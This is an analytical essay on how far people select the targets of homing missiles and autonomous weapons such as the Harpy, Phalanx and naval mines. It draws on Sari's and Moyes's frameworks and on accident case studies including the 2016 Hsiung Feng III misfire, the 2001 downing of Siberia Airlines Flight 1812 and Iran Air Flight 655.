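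Redirection replaces the first choice with a new one, so the person has to judge the new target as well. An abort ends the attack, which shortens the period in which the missile can strike. NAVAIR's *New Harpoon Block II+ missile completes operational test shot* lists an abort option among the missile's improvements. By contrast, Lipton (2023), in the *New York Times*, writes that homing munitions such as AMRAAM generally cannot be recalled once fired. Some slower weapons give people more opportunity to intervene. Loitering weapons circle over an area before they attack, and Boulanin and Verbruggen describe some whose operators can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

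An abort button helps only if someone notices that something is wrong. An operator who watches video from the weapon may see a ferry come into view. The officer in the strait, who sees only symbols, may have no reason to stop the attack even if the seeker has picked the wrong ship. An update can help even if nobody notices the error, as long as the radar track still belongs to the right ship.

Some campaigners would make the ability to abort an attack a minimum condition of human control. Scharre quotes a standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that requires this, along with full awareness of the target area and time to deliberate. He objects that the standard, interpreted strictly, would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. This is a strong objection to a universal minimum, since nobody can call back a shell, but a weaker one to requiring a communications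 link for missiles with long flights and large acquisition areas, where much can change after launch. Scharre also expects armed forces to favour links because missing or hitting the wrong target wastes scarce and expensive weapons. But an enemy may jam the link, and the attack then depends on what the officer knew at launch.

### Moyes on area and duration

Moyes argues in *Target profiles* that a commander launching a weapon has to anticipate how it will interact with its surroundings, and that this judgement becomes weaker as the area gets larger and the weapon operates for longer. The commander's information is then likely to be less detailed and the result less predictable. The information may also be out of date by the time the sensor process begins. Article 36 cites a March 2019 statement in which the International Committee of the Red Cross said that planning assumptions must remain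 valid until the attack is carried out.

Moyes also connects these limits to the idea of a single attack. The law of war requires human judgement about each attack, so if one launch can cover a vast area for days, several attacks may be counted as one and receive only one judgement. Limits on area and time make it possible for a commander to know enough to judge an attack, but people still have to gather the information and take responsibility for using it.

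Moyes's argument is about weapons with target profiles, and it applies only partly to a signal selected by a person. Someone who lays a mine has to foresee every ship that might pass for months, whereas an officer who fires a missile at a warship has judged one ship, which will still be a valid target ten minutes later unless it surrenders. But the officer's information about where the ship is and what is near it goes out of date. If the seeker has followed the ship since before launch, a longer flight does little to weaken the choice of target, though bystanders may have moved close to the point of impact. If the seeker still has to find the ship, Moyes's argument applies almost in full, because anything in the acquisition area could become the target.

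A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) argues that the US Department of War should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement, rather than "fixate" on what an operator can do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon. The two views are easy to combine for the missile in the strait, since an officer who cannot intervene later has more reason to check the traffic and the age of the position before firing.

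Computers can help with that check. Hatch and colleagues say that the targeting system for the anti-ship Tomahawk calculated a probability of success, and the National Research Council suggested that commanders should have a similar prediction for each attack. But the probability of failure combines the chance that the missile hits nothing with the chance that it hits another ship, and the officer needs to know the second separately.

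## How do weapons that find their own targets differ?

Two weapons that home on radar emissions may destroy the same air-defence radar but differ in whether a person picked it. An air force's crews can fire a missile such as HARM at one radar that they have found and identified, or they can send the Israeli Harpy into an area to attack any radar whose emission matches one in its library.

### An anti-radar missile and the Harpy

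The crew completes the search before launching the missile, by detecting an emission and judging that it comes from an enemy radar.

The Harpy's crew may launch it without having detected anything. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes its attack in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, relying partly on the manufacturer's account. Before launch, people load a library of hostile air-defence radar signatures and choose the area where the weapon will circle. The Harpy flies to the area, searches for emissions and compares each one it detects with the library. If the match is close enough, it dives on the source without confirmation from a person. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack.

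People define the kind of target in both cases. The Harpy's users choose in advance which types of radar to target and how certain a match must be. But no person picks the particular radar that the Harpy hits. That depends on which radars transmit while it is overhead. The missile's crew can also roughly predict when and where the strike will happen, because they know the radar's approximate location and the flight lasts minutes. The Harpy's crew knows only the search area and the hours during which the weapon can stay in the air.

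This matters most for what people can check beforehand. A crew that has located a radar can find out whether it is beside a village or a hospital. The Harpy's crew can study the search area as a whole, but not the surroundings of a radar it does not know exists.

The Harpy is less likely than many searching weapons to misidentify the kind of object it has found. Sari points out that it recognises its target by the hostile emission, which is also the feature that defines the target category. A weapon that identifies a tank by its shape or heat relies on a more indirect sign. However, the emission does not show who lives next to the transmitter.

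Armed forces accept the loss of knowledge because they often cannot locate a target in time. Radar crews, for example, move their equipment and switch it off. According to Article 36, the perceived military advantages of target profiles include speed, the ability to sustain an attack, and the ability to strike objects whose exact position is unknown. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that loitering weapons, such as the Harpy, were the only offensive weapons known to be able to find and attack targets on their own.

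### Five weapons compared

The same questions apply to the naval mine in the strait and to two other weapons. After release, a sensor-fuzed anti-armour munition scans the ground below and fires at a vehicle that matches its target profile, which in some designs is a particular heat pattern. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships from missiles and aircraft since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result without operator input during the engagement.

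| Weapon | Who defines the kind of target? | Who picks the particular one? | Who knows when and where it will be hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radar missile fired at an identified radar | The crew, from the emission it has received | The crew | The crew, roughly: near the radar's position, within minutes |
| Harpy | The people who compile its library | Nobody; it attacks an emission that matches | Nobody, beyond the search area and the flight time |
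| Naval mine | The people who set its profile | Nobody; it explodes when a matching ship arrives | The crew knows the place, but nobody knows the time |
| Sensor-fuzed munition | Its designers | Nobody; it fires at a vehicle that matches | The crew, roughly: in the chosen area, soon after release |
| Phalanx | Its designers and the crew that sets its limits | Nobody; it fires at an object that matches, under the crew's supervision | Nobody in advance; near the ship, if an attack comes |

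Only the choice of the particular target separates the anti-radar missile from the other four weapons. People define the kind of target for all five. Knowledge of the time and place does not separate them cleanly, because the crew that lays a mine knows where the explosion will happen far more exactly than the officer who fires a missile at a moving warship.

The word "select" tends to obscure what people and the weapon each contribute. Sari recounts that in 2018 the United Kingdom told the UN expert group that systems such as Phalanx can detect a target by parameters that a controller specifies, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. No sailor picks the incoming missile at which Phalanx fires, though the UK's statement may fairly describe how little reasoning the gun's computer does. Sari sees two possible meanings of "target selection". If it includes choosing a category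 of target as well as searching for a member of it, then people do part of the selecting even with the Harpy. If it means only the search, the Harpy does all the selecting, but the definition leaves out what people contributed.

The four weapons are not equally dangerous, even though no person chooses their targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that defensive systems such as Phalanx work under human supervision and are meant to fire by themselves only when people would have too little time to respond. Sari says these systems have mostly been used against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. For sensor-fuzed munitions, Article 36 notes legal limits on the number of submunitions and how long they stay active.

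The chance that a searching weapon hits a military target depends on what else in the area fits its target profile. Article 36 gives the example of a profile that fits all vehicle engines. If three tanks and nine lorries are in the area and a weapon with that profile is equally likely to strike any of them, a single strike has a one in four chance of hitting a tank. If a person has instead selected one tank and the seeker stays on it, the lorries do not affect the chance of hitting that tank, although the explosion may still harm people in them.

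Time has a similar effect on a mine. Suppose one merchant ship in a thousand sounds enough like the warship to set off the mine, and each passage is independent. The chance that at least one merchant ship would have triggered the mine is about 10% after 100 passages and 63% after 1,000. Designers can lower these figures by narrowing the profile, but Article 36 warns that a very narrow profile may also fail to match the intended target.

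Sari would exclude mines from this group. He argues that mines and booby-traps typically do not apply discriminating criteria or compare targets, but only react to whatever sets them off. But Moyes includes mines among the weapons that apply force to a "what".

Sari's description suits a landmine with a pressure plate, and the treaty definition he cites is mainly about mines on land. The description fits the mine in the strait poorly, because a mine that explodes for one kind of engine noise and not for another applies a criterion. Comparison between targets doesn't distinguish the Harpy either, since it can attack the first radar that matches without comparing it with a second. The difference is that the Harpy searches for targets while the mine waits for them. This affects how large an area is at risk, but no one has chosen the object that either weapon hits.

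### Sari's three configurations

Sari treats the choice of a target as a series of steps instead of one decision. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political and military leaders first decide which kinds of target may be attacked. Intelligence staff find candidates and compile a file on each. Other staff check the quality of the intelligence, and each candidate undergoes a formal legal review. A commander then ranks and approves the remaining targets. Finally, the crew carrying out the attack confirms that the object it has found is the one on the list, a step called positive identification. For urgent targets, staff do the same work faster and less formally. Each step removes candidates, and a machine could in principle perform any of them.

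Sari then distinguishes three ways in which a weapon could take part, according to how much of this narrowing people have left to it.

In the simplest configuration, people have already narrowed the candidates down to one object, and the weapon only has to reach it. Sari includes here both bombs that fly to fixed coordinates and homing missiles that someone directs at a specific target, even if the missile locks on after launch. One of his examples is HARM when it is fired at a radar that the launching crew has already identified. The missile's seeker makes the strike more accurate, but Sari denies that it selects anything, because selection means choosing among alternatives and the missile has only one target.

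In the intermediate configuration, people choose a category of target and an area, and the weapon finds members of that category. The Harpy is an example because it has to search for candidates and determine whether each is a hostile radar. When it finds a match, it can attack without further human approval. If several radars match, such a weapon may also have to rank them.

The remaining configuration would automate the whole process, from discovering possible targets to approving one. Sari considers this unrealistic for a deployed weapon at present, because the weapon would need something like the computing power of an intelligence centre, live access to intelligence from other sources and a way to judge how reliable those sources were. He notes that even headquarters have automated only separate tasks. His argument depends on current limits in computing and communications, so it may not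 hold for long.

The usual counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. A UN panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and described a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that, even if the report is right, it does not show that the munition assessed intelligence or reviewed whether its targets were lawful. If the Kargu-2 found and attacked people or vehicles by itself, it did roughly what the Harpy does with radars.

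Sari uses the three configurations to work out who must verify a target under the law of war, and when. The configurations also show why two weapons with similar sensors can belong in different groups. The claim that a homing missile has no alternative targets is the weak point, because a seeker that switches on near an outdated ship position may detect several ships even though its crew chose only one.

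Sari bases his answer on what the crew expects. He quotes a 2025 paper in which the United States told the UN expert group that operators generally fire such a weapon when they expect it to lock on to the intended target. That reasonably describes normal practice, but it makes the classification depend on what the crew knew and expected, which nobody can discover by examining the missile.

### One missile, two uses

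Sari concedes in a footnote that a missile "shades into" the intermediate group if the crew widens the release settings to let the seeker lock on to any target of a given class within a search area. A crew could then use an anti-radar missile much as it would use a Harpy, though for a shorter time.

Suppose a crew has identified one radar on a hill, and three others of the same type stand in the valley behind it. If the crew sets its missile to respond only to emissions from the hill, it has chosen the radar that the missile will attack. If it sets the same missile, with the same seeker, to respond to emissions of that type from either the hill or the valley, the missile may hit any of the four radars, and the crew has chosen only the group.

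A person has actually selected the signal only if someone has identified a particular emission and the settings keep the seeker from accepting a different one. Narrow settings alone are not enough. A crew might restrict the search to an empty hilltop, hoping that a radar will appear there, but they would have chosen only a place and a type of emission, not a particular radar. Wide settings may make no practical difference if the identified radar is the only one for a hundred kilometres.

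Some missiles are designed both to search for targets themselves and to attack a target that a person has designated. The original Brimstone searches for vehicles with its own radar. A later dual-mode version can also home on laser light reflected from a vehicle that a person has marked. With the Harpoon, a crew that knows a ship's distance and bearing can set the missile's seeker to switch on near the ship. If the crew knows only the bearing, it can fire the missile in that direction and have the seeker search a much longer stretch of sea. The first method ties the missile fairly closely to one ship, but with the second, the missile may attack whichever ship it detects first.

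Whether a weapon selects its own target can depend on the user's rules, as with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. Its maker, Rafael, says the bomb learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and compares them with what its camera-like sensor detects. Sari explains that in normal use the operator chooses the type and assigns a particular target to each weapon. If the bomb cannot find its assigned target, Rafael lets the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack something else. The company has also said that automatic selection of a second target could later be added.

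Sari then imagines a similar weapon with a much larger task than the Harpy's. Its users send it to find mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions they do not know. The weapon classifies the vehicles it detects, ranks those that qualify and follows one until impact. People would still have approved the categories and the ranking criteria, but the weapon would identify targets by learned visual features, which a civilian vehicle may also have.

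A government that wanted to regulate only the search mode would therefore have to regulate settings and orders as well as equipment. Compliance with rules on settings and orders is harder for outsiders to verify, because a missile's wreckage may not show which mode its crew used.

### The Hsiung Feng III accident

A missile built to attack a designated ship can also hit an object that nobody designated. On the morning of 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese corvette accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, while preparing for an inspection in Zuoying naval harbour. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's official watchdog, reconstructed the events in its *彈劾案文*, the impeachment of the naval officers it held responsible.

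The crew had attached simulators in two of the four missile positions, and the other two held live missiles. Safety rules for tests forbade fitting a live missile with the connectors that complete the firing circuit. The crew fitted them to all four positions anyway, because the chief petty officer in charge believed the inspection required the whole system to be ready. The chief set the control console to combat mode, told a petty officer to enter two simulated targets, and left the room for five to seven minutes.

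The petty officer, now alone, practised the firing procedure without noticing that the console was still in combat mode. According to the Control Yuan's investigation report (*調查報告*), the petty officer chose an attack mode in which the system automatically picked two missiles, one a simulator and the other live. The live missile left its launcher at 8.15. The petty officer pressed the button to cancel, but the missile flew on.

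About two minutes later, the missile reached the area of the simulated target near the Penghu islands and hit a fishing boat, the *Hsiang Li Sheng*. The captain, Huang Wen-chung, died, and three other people on board were injured. Pan's *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* reports that the missile went through the stern without exploding and sank about 74 km from the harbour. DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) describes the boat as a 60-ton trawler.

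The Control Yuan's report covers discipline, training and paperwork at length but does not discuss the seeker. The missile was designed to home on ships, so the seeker very likely found the boat and steered the missile to it, though a chance collision is possible. Suppose the boat was 20 metres long and lay side-on somewhere in a strip of sea one kilometre wide. A missile flying low and straight through the strip at random would hit it about once in fifty attempts, and a hit would be even less likely in a wider strip.

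If so, the seeker worked as its designers intended. The target the petty officer had entered gave the missile a location to fly to, but the data had not come from a ship. The seeker then probably switched on near that location and followed a return from the first or only suitable object it detected. Its designers had decided what sort of return it would accept. Nobody had chosen the boat, and nobody on the corvette knew a strike was about to happen.

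The accident is a poor guide to how often homing missiles hit the wrong ship in combat, since no one had meant to fire and no one had checked a real track. But it is evidence that the seeker does more than improve accuracy. A missile from Sari's simplest configuration found an object in an area and homed on it, which is the part of an attack that he assigns to the Harpy. The seeker needed a position and a return to follow, but it worked without a person choosing the target.

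Officials blamed people and procedures. Chen reports in *MND explains cause of missile incident* that the defence ministry found a series of missteps and violations of procedure, and that the navy's chief of staff also blamed a lack of clear instructions. The Control Yuan found that ships of this class had carried the missile for nearly six years without a drill manual. Inspectors had once specified the use of simulators and training mode on their scoring sheet, but later versions were ambiguous. Crews on two ships had fitted connectors to live missiles at earlier inspections without being corrected. The petty officer had slept about four hours.

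In 2017 a court in Kaohsiung convicted three of the crew of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to between 14 months and two years in prison, according to Liberty Times Net. Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018) reports that an appeal court upheld two of the sentences and reduced the third.

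## What happens when the missile follows the wrong object?

The missile that hit the fishing boat off Penghu never had a real target. In other accidents, a crew fired at a real object it had selected, and the missile struck something else. This can happen when a second object lies in the same beam or search area, when the selected signal disappears and the seeker takes up a different one, or when a decoy draws the seeker away. In the best documented case, the loss of a Russian airliner over the Black Sea in 2001, the airliner was flying beyond the target, and the seeker may also have lost the target's signal.

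### An airliner beyond the drone

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian air-defence crews were firing at target drones from Cape Opuk in Crimea. One of their weapons was the S-200, a large Soviet missile built to shoot down heavy bombers. It uses semi-active homing, with a radar on the ground supplying the beam. The S-200 crew was aiming at a small Reys drone. Far beyond the drone, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 was flying over the sea at about 11,100 metres from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk.

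The missile missed the drone, homed on the airliner and exploded some 15 metres above it, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*. All 78 people on board died. In its final statement, the Interstate Aviation Committee, the Moscow-based body that investigated the crash, named the missile, the warhead and the launch position but did not explain how the missile got from the drone to the airliner.

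Vladimir Rushailo, who headed the Russian commission on the crash, said the missile had covered 154 miles (248 km) in 220 seconds, BreakingNews.ie reported. Other estimates range from 240 to 300 km. According to the Kyiv Post's *Anatomy of a disaster*, a Ukrainian military spokesman said all firing should have stayed within a 39-kilometre zone. Rushailo's figures give an average speed of about 1.1 km a second, at which a missile would reach the edge of such a zone in 35 seconds. The missile therefore struck roughly 200 km beyond where the crew intended, and about three minutes late.

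A radar beam continues past the object it is pointed at and widens with distance. A beam one degree wide, for example, is about 700 metres across at 39 km and over four kilometres across at 240 km, and any aircraft inside it reflects some of the energy. The radar can still separate two aircraft in one beam by their distance or their closing speed. But according to the expert interviewed about a later accident in Meduza's *A military expert explains what could have led Syria to shoot down* (2018), the S-200 can also fire in a mode that measures the target's direction and not its distance. If the crew in Crimea used that mode, they could separate the airliner from the drone only by closing speed, and one witness says the two were flying at similar speeds.

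That witness is Sergei Balabanov, a retired colonel of Ukraine's security service, who says he was at the command post during the firing and later investigated it. In 2016 Russia's Investigative Committee republished his interview with the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, along with one by a Russian investigator, Sergei Boyko. The two men disagree about how the airliner became the target, and American officials had suggested a third explanation. Another reason for caution is that the newspaper used the interviews to blame Ukraine for the loss of a Malaysian airliner over Donbas in 2014.

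| Explanation | Who gave it | Did the missile leave the selected object? |
|---|---|---|
| The S-200's radar detected the airliner, and the crew mistook it for the drone | Balabanov | No; the mistake was in the selection |
| The two returns coincided on the radar, and after launch the missile switched to the larger aircraft | Boyko | Yes |
| Another missile destroyed the drone, and the S-200 missile flew on and locked on to the airliner | US military officials, in early private assessments | Yes, once the selected signal had gone |

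Balabanov's explanation fits badly with the rest of his story, in which the crew reported during the flight that guidance had failed. If the crew's radar had been following the airliner steadily since before launch, they would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

Boyko's version resembles one in the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Missile Downs Russian Jet*, which says the missile changed direction because the drone's radar signal was weaker than the jet's. That explanation needs qualifying because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. If the drone was 39 km from the radar and the airliner 240 km, the airliner had to reflect about 1,400 times as strongly to produce an equal echo at the launch site. An airliner reflects much more strongly than a small drone, but perhaps not 1,400 times as strongly. The missile is more likely to have followed the airliner's echo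 after it had passed the drone, or after the drone was no longer there.

Whatever caused the change of target, the ground radar must have followed the airliner. The missile had no transmitter of its own, and an airliner flies more than 40 km in three minutes, so a beam that stayed where it was would probably have lost it. Within a week of the crash, Russian experts on the investigating commission also believed that the radar had locked on to the wrong target, according to the CIA's *Ukraine* (2001), a declassified intelligence brief. "The missile switched targets" is therefore an imprecise description, because the radar that was supposed to keep the missile on the crew's chosen target shifted to another aircraft, and the missile followed.

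### How firm is the finding?

Ukraine denied responsibility for more than a week. Its defence minister, Oleksandr Kuzmuk, told parliament that the crews had tested the missile at too short a range to reach the airliner, and the air-defence commander said the missile had come down 180 km from the crash. Kuzmuk later admitted he had never doubted that an S-200 had brought down the airliner. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Admits to Downing Russian Airliner* (2001) recounts that on 24 October President Leonid Kuchma apologised to the families, accepted Kuzmuk's resignation and banned all missile launches until a safety check was complete.

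In 2007 an appeals court in Kyiv rejected a claim by four Israeli families and upheld a ruling that the Interstate Aviation Committee's findings did not support its conclusion that a missile caused the crash. The judges did not consider other possible causes, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash*. Andriy Kozlov, a lawyer for the Ukrainian government, argued that the committee's documents gave launch times that differed by up to a minute, that nobody had found parts of the missile at the crash site, and that the metal balls in the victims' bodies varied more than those in an S-200 warhead.

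Kozlov also said that the committee's materials contradicted each other. Some said that the crew had lost control of the missile, while others said that radar had kept the airliner under observation until the warhead went off. These accounts are consistent if the radar was the S-200's own. Once that radar had moved to the wrong aircraft, the crew could no longer have brought the semi-active missile to the drone, and the beam would have kept guiding it to the airliner.

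The evidence that a missile hit the plane is much stronger than the evidence for any account of how the missile switched targets. A member of the state commission told Interfax (*No need to collect more proof of Ukrainian air defense's guilt*) that radars on the shore had recorded the missile's path, and that investigators had pieces of the fuselage and of the warhead's contents. Together with Ukraine's own admissions in 2001, this makes another cause unlikely. The court's ruling shows only that the families had not proved their case to the judges' satisfaction.

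### Safeguards at Cape Opuk

The commanders closed too small an area. The military spokesman said the closed airspace stretched about 90 km out to sea, and Balabanov says 180 km. By either figure, the airliner was well outside it, on an ordinary international route. The missile had a rated range of 255 km and, Balabanov says, could sometimes fly more than 300 km. The closure covered the place where the commanders expected to hit the drone, but not the distance the missile could fly if it missed.

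Balabanov thought the closed area should have had a radius of at least twice the missile's range, or more than 500 km. A circle of that size around Cape Opuk reaches across the Black Sea into Turkey. No Ukrainian commander could have closed it, so by his standard nobody should fire the S-200 there. Ukraine seems to have reached the same conclusion, since by December 2002 it had asked to use Russian ranges for these missiles. Boyko adds that Ukraine had announced the exercise only within its own territory. About a minute before the launch, the airliner entered airspace that Russian controllers were monitoring.

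The missile could also self-destruct in flight. According to Balabanov, the crew told the general in charge, Volodymyr Dyakov, that guidance had failed and that he should order the missile to self-destruct. Dyakov did not give the order. He asked whether the crew was ready to fire a second missile. The crew said it was, and he then ordered a different system, the S-300, to shoot down the drone. Balabanov thinks a second S-200 might have hit an Armenian airliner in the same sector.

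If this account is accurate, an abort option offers less protection than people usually expect. The crew had a working abort command, noticed the problem and had perhaps three minutes to act. But the decision was up to an officer who was focused on the drone, which was still flying in front of foreign observers. Boyko, too, says the crews were under pressure from their superiors to hit the target.

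Updates did not help either. In semi-active homing, the radar beam continuously updates the missile on the target's position, so when the radar moved to the airliner, the updates guided the missile more accurately toward the wrong target.

That day, the Ukrainian forces were using the site for the first time and testing a new search radar and an automatic link that sent its data to the missile units. Soviet factories had made the missiles in 1979. Balabanov gives their service life as 20 years, which would mean they had expired, but the air-defence commander gave it as 25. None of the three explanations in the table depends on a worn-out part or a faulty link, though a better radar picture might have revealed the airliner.

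Investigators described the cause differently. According to Flight International, the commission's report called it *force majeure*, an event beyond anyone's control. The commission member who spoke to Interfax blamed things that people did control, namely the safety system for the launches, the way the launches were organised and the qualifications of the people at their posts.

### The same missile off Syria

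On 17 September 2018, Syrian crews fired S-200 missiles at Israeli aircraft that were attacking western Syria. One of the missiles shot down a Russian Il-20 military aircraft and killed the 15 people on board.

The expert interviewed by Meduza suggested that the Syrians may have fired in the mode that gives a target's direction but not its distance. The system's target displays are about the size of a matchbox, so an operator could easily fail to notice that two aircraft in nearly the same direction were many kilometres apart. The expert added that the crew should have established what the target was, whose it was and exactly where it was before firing, and that they apparently did none of this.

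The hypothesis does not settle whether the crew selected the wrong aircraft, which matters most for classifying the accident. The crew may have had its radar on an Israeli jet, and the beam or the missile moved to the larger, slower Russian Il-20. Russia's accusation that the Israeli pilots had hidden behind the Il-20 would fit this version, because it puts both aircraft in the same direction. Or the crew may have had its radar on the Il-20 all along and mistaken it for an attacker, in which case the missile went to the aircraft the crew had selected and the error was in the selection. An outsider cannot tell which happened without the crew's recordings.

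Knowing the distance would have helped in both cases. It would have shown the crew that there were two aircraft and given the radar a way to separate their returns.

### Decoys and a second search

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine naval aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships. The Exocet homes with its own radar, and the pilots cannot influence it after launch. The frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff, a cloud of thin reflecting strips that produces a false radar return. Both missiles then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that the government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and supplies. Twelve men died, six of them merchant seamen.

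*Atlantic Conveyor*, an unsigned history of the ship's loss, reconstructs the last part of the flight. The missiles seemed to be searching for a new target as they passed behind *Ambuscade*, so they must already have rejected a false one. The aircraft carrier *Hermes* lay ahead of them, bow-on and just coming out of her own chaff. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was turning hard to port onto her ordered course and was almost side-on. A ship usually reflects more radar energy from the side than from the bow, so when the missiles searched again, they would have detected the *Atlantic Conveyor* as the larger target.

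*Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, a page on Ambuscade's own website, is more cautious, saying only that the chaff "may have diverted the missile away from us and towards her". This caution is sensible, because both accounts are British and infer what the seekers did from where the missiles flew. Neither establishes which return the Argentine pilots selected. If it was Ambuscade's, the missiles turned away from the ship the pilots had chosen. If the pilots selected a large return farther back, it may have been the *Atlantic Conveyor*'s from the start, and the chaff may have delayed the missiles without changing their target. A naval board of inquiry reported in July 1982, but The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* lists a file of its witness statements as still closed.

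If the reconstruction is right, the second search is the important step. Until then, each missile had been following either a return that a pilot had given it or a decoy that had replaced that return. When it had neither to follow, it searched the sea ahead and took the largest return it found. The searching weapons in the previous section work the same way, though size alone is a very crude target profile. No person had selected a ship for this part of the flight, which lasted only seconds, and the pilot's choice, made many kilometres away, probably no longer determined which ship was hit.

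The decoys that protected the warships exposed another ship, the *Atlantic Conveyor*. She had no decoys of her own, partly because the navy had little time to prepare her and did not rate her a high-value unit, and partly because officials disagreed over whether it was legal to arm a civilian auxiliary. Someone firing chaff controls where the false radar return appears but has little control over what the missile detects next.

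This diversion at least sent the missiles from one part of a military force to another. Hansard's *HC Deb 06 July 1982 vol 27 c87W* (1982) records a defence minister telling Parliament that the ship went down with six Wessex and three Chinook helicopters, as well as ammunition. The loss of the helicopters forced British troops to cross East Falkland on foot. Argentina may have gained more from the accident than it would have from hitting the frigate. But the seeker favoured a large return regardless of the cargo, and a hospital ship of the same size, lying at the same angle, would have produced much the same return.

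### Why the accidents give no error rate

It is hard to calculate from public records how often a missile leaves the object its crew selected. The calculation requires the number of firings in which this happened and the number in which it could have happened. Newspapers and inquiries report some of the firings in which it happened, but armed forces rarely publish the total, which would have to include every exercise in which a missile hit its target drone as intended.

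After the Black Sea accident, the Ukrainian air-defence commander, Volodymyr Tkachov, made an unusual attempt to account for every missile fired. The Jamestown Foundation reports that on 8 October 2001 he told journalists and diplomats that his forces had fired 23 missiles, of which 21 had hit their targets and two had destroyed themselves in the air. If one of the 23 in fact hit the airliner, the failure rate for the exercise was about 4%. With so few firings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 22%, which is too wide to be of much use.

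The larger problem is that people only know about this exercise because it killed 78 people, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose the true chance of such a failure is one in 10,000 firings. Most exercises of 23 missiles would then have no failures and attract no attention, so they would never enter the sample. The rare exercise that did have a failure would still show a rate of at least one in 23.

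Tkachov's figures are also wrong. The 21 hits and two self-destructions add up to 23, so the missile that hit the airliner must have been counted as one or the other. An official record of firings can therefore hide the event that a researcher wants to count. If the airliner had been ten minutes late, the missile would probably have fallen into the sea, and the tally would have been the same.

Other accidents are hard to categorize. On 10 May 2020 an Iranian frigate fired an anti-ship missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman and hit the Iranian support vessel *Konarak*, killing 19 sailors. Whether the missile left its target depends on which return the frigate's crew had selected. The uncertainty is greater in wartime, because the side that fired may never learn what it hit, and the side that was hit does not know what the intended target was.

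Even a complete count for one missile in one place would not apply elsewhere. The chance that another ship is present depends heavily on traffic and on the age of the position, as the calculation for the warship in the strait showed. A navy could learn little about the risk in a shipping lane from a thousand faultless firings on an empty range. To estimate that risk, it would have to record for each firing what the crew selected, what the missile struck and what else was within the seeker's reach.

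## What happens when the person selects the wrong signal?

A missile that stays on the selected signal can still kill the wrong people. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner with two missiles. The missiles flew where the crew had sent them, but the crew had misidentified the aircraft shown as a symbol on a screen.

### What an operator has to go on

Operators of radar-guided weapons rarely see their targets. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the large screens on the Vincennes showed each track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, and operators could attach a short label. The large screens did not show height, which operators had to call up on a smaller display. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

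To learn more, a crew can use identification friend or foe (IFF), the electronic challenge mentioned earlier for Nike. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that IFF has five modes, which can work in parallel. An encrypted Mode 4 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A Mode III reply is much weaker evidence of identity, because airliners and military aircraft can all send it.

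| Evidence | What it may show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, height and heading | Whether the object moves like an airliner, a fighter or a missile | Different objects can fly the same path for a time |
| IFF reply | A friend, or an aircraft using a civilian code | Silence may mean broken equipment, and an attacker can send a civilian code |
| Radar emissions | The type of radar, and so perhaps the type of aircraft | A pilot can leave the radar off |
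| Timetables and air routes | That a civilian flight is due | Flights run late, and an attacker can use an air route |
| Radio challenge | The pilot's own account | The pilot may be listening to another frequency |
| Sight | The object itself | Someone, or a camera, has to be close enough |

The Vincennes inquiry called visual identification the only positive way to distinguish friendly or civilian aircraft from hostile ones. But the rules in the Persian Gulf let a captain fire without it, and the United States had too few aircraft there to inspect every contact. Before firing, the Vincennes's captain asked for the agreement of a superior, who gave it on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft. The superior had no usable live data link to check the identification, so the agreement was based on the same information the captain had.

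Requiring a real second source can make a weapon too slow to be useful. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence, reports that after two friendly-fire accidents in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot system needed specific permission from an Air Force controller before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, thought this effectively removed the system from combat, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

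### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 6.47 GMT its radar detected an aircraft 47 nautical miles away, leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The aircraft was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. A sailor checked the timetable but overlooked the flight, which was 27 minutes late. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* also attributes the oversight to the dark control room and a difference in time zones.

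At about 6.50 an operator reported a military IFF reply in Mode II, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen. About a minute later an officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, and nobody answered. At 6.54, when the aircraft was ten miles away, Rogers fired two missiles. They hit it at eight miles and killed about 290 people.

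The ship's recordings contain only a civilian Mode III code from the Airbus. The inquiry concluded that the operator had selected the Airbus's symbol as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the zone from which the equipment accepted replies stayed at Bandar Abbas. Radio signals near the sea were travelling unusually far that day, so the ship could have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there, which the operator would then have attributed to the Airbus.

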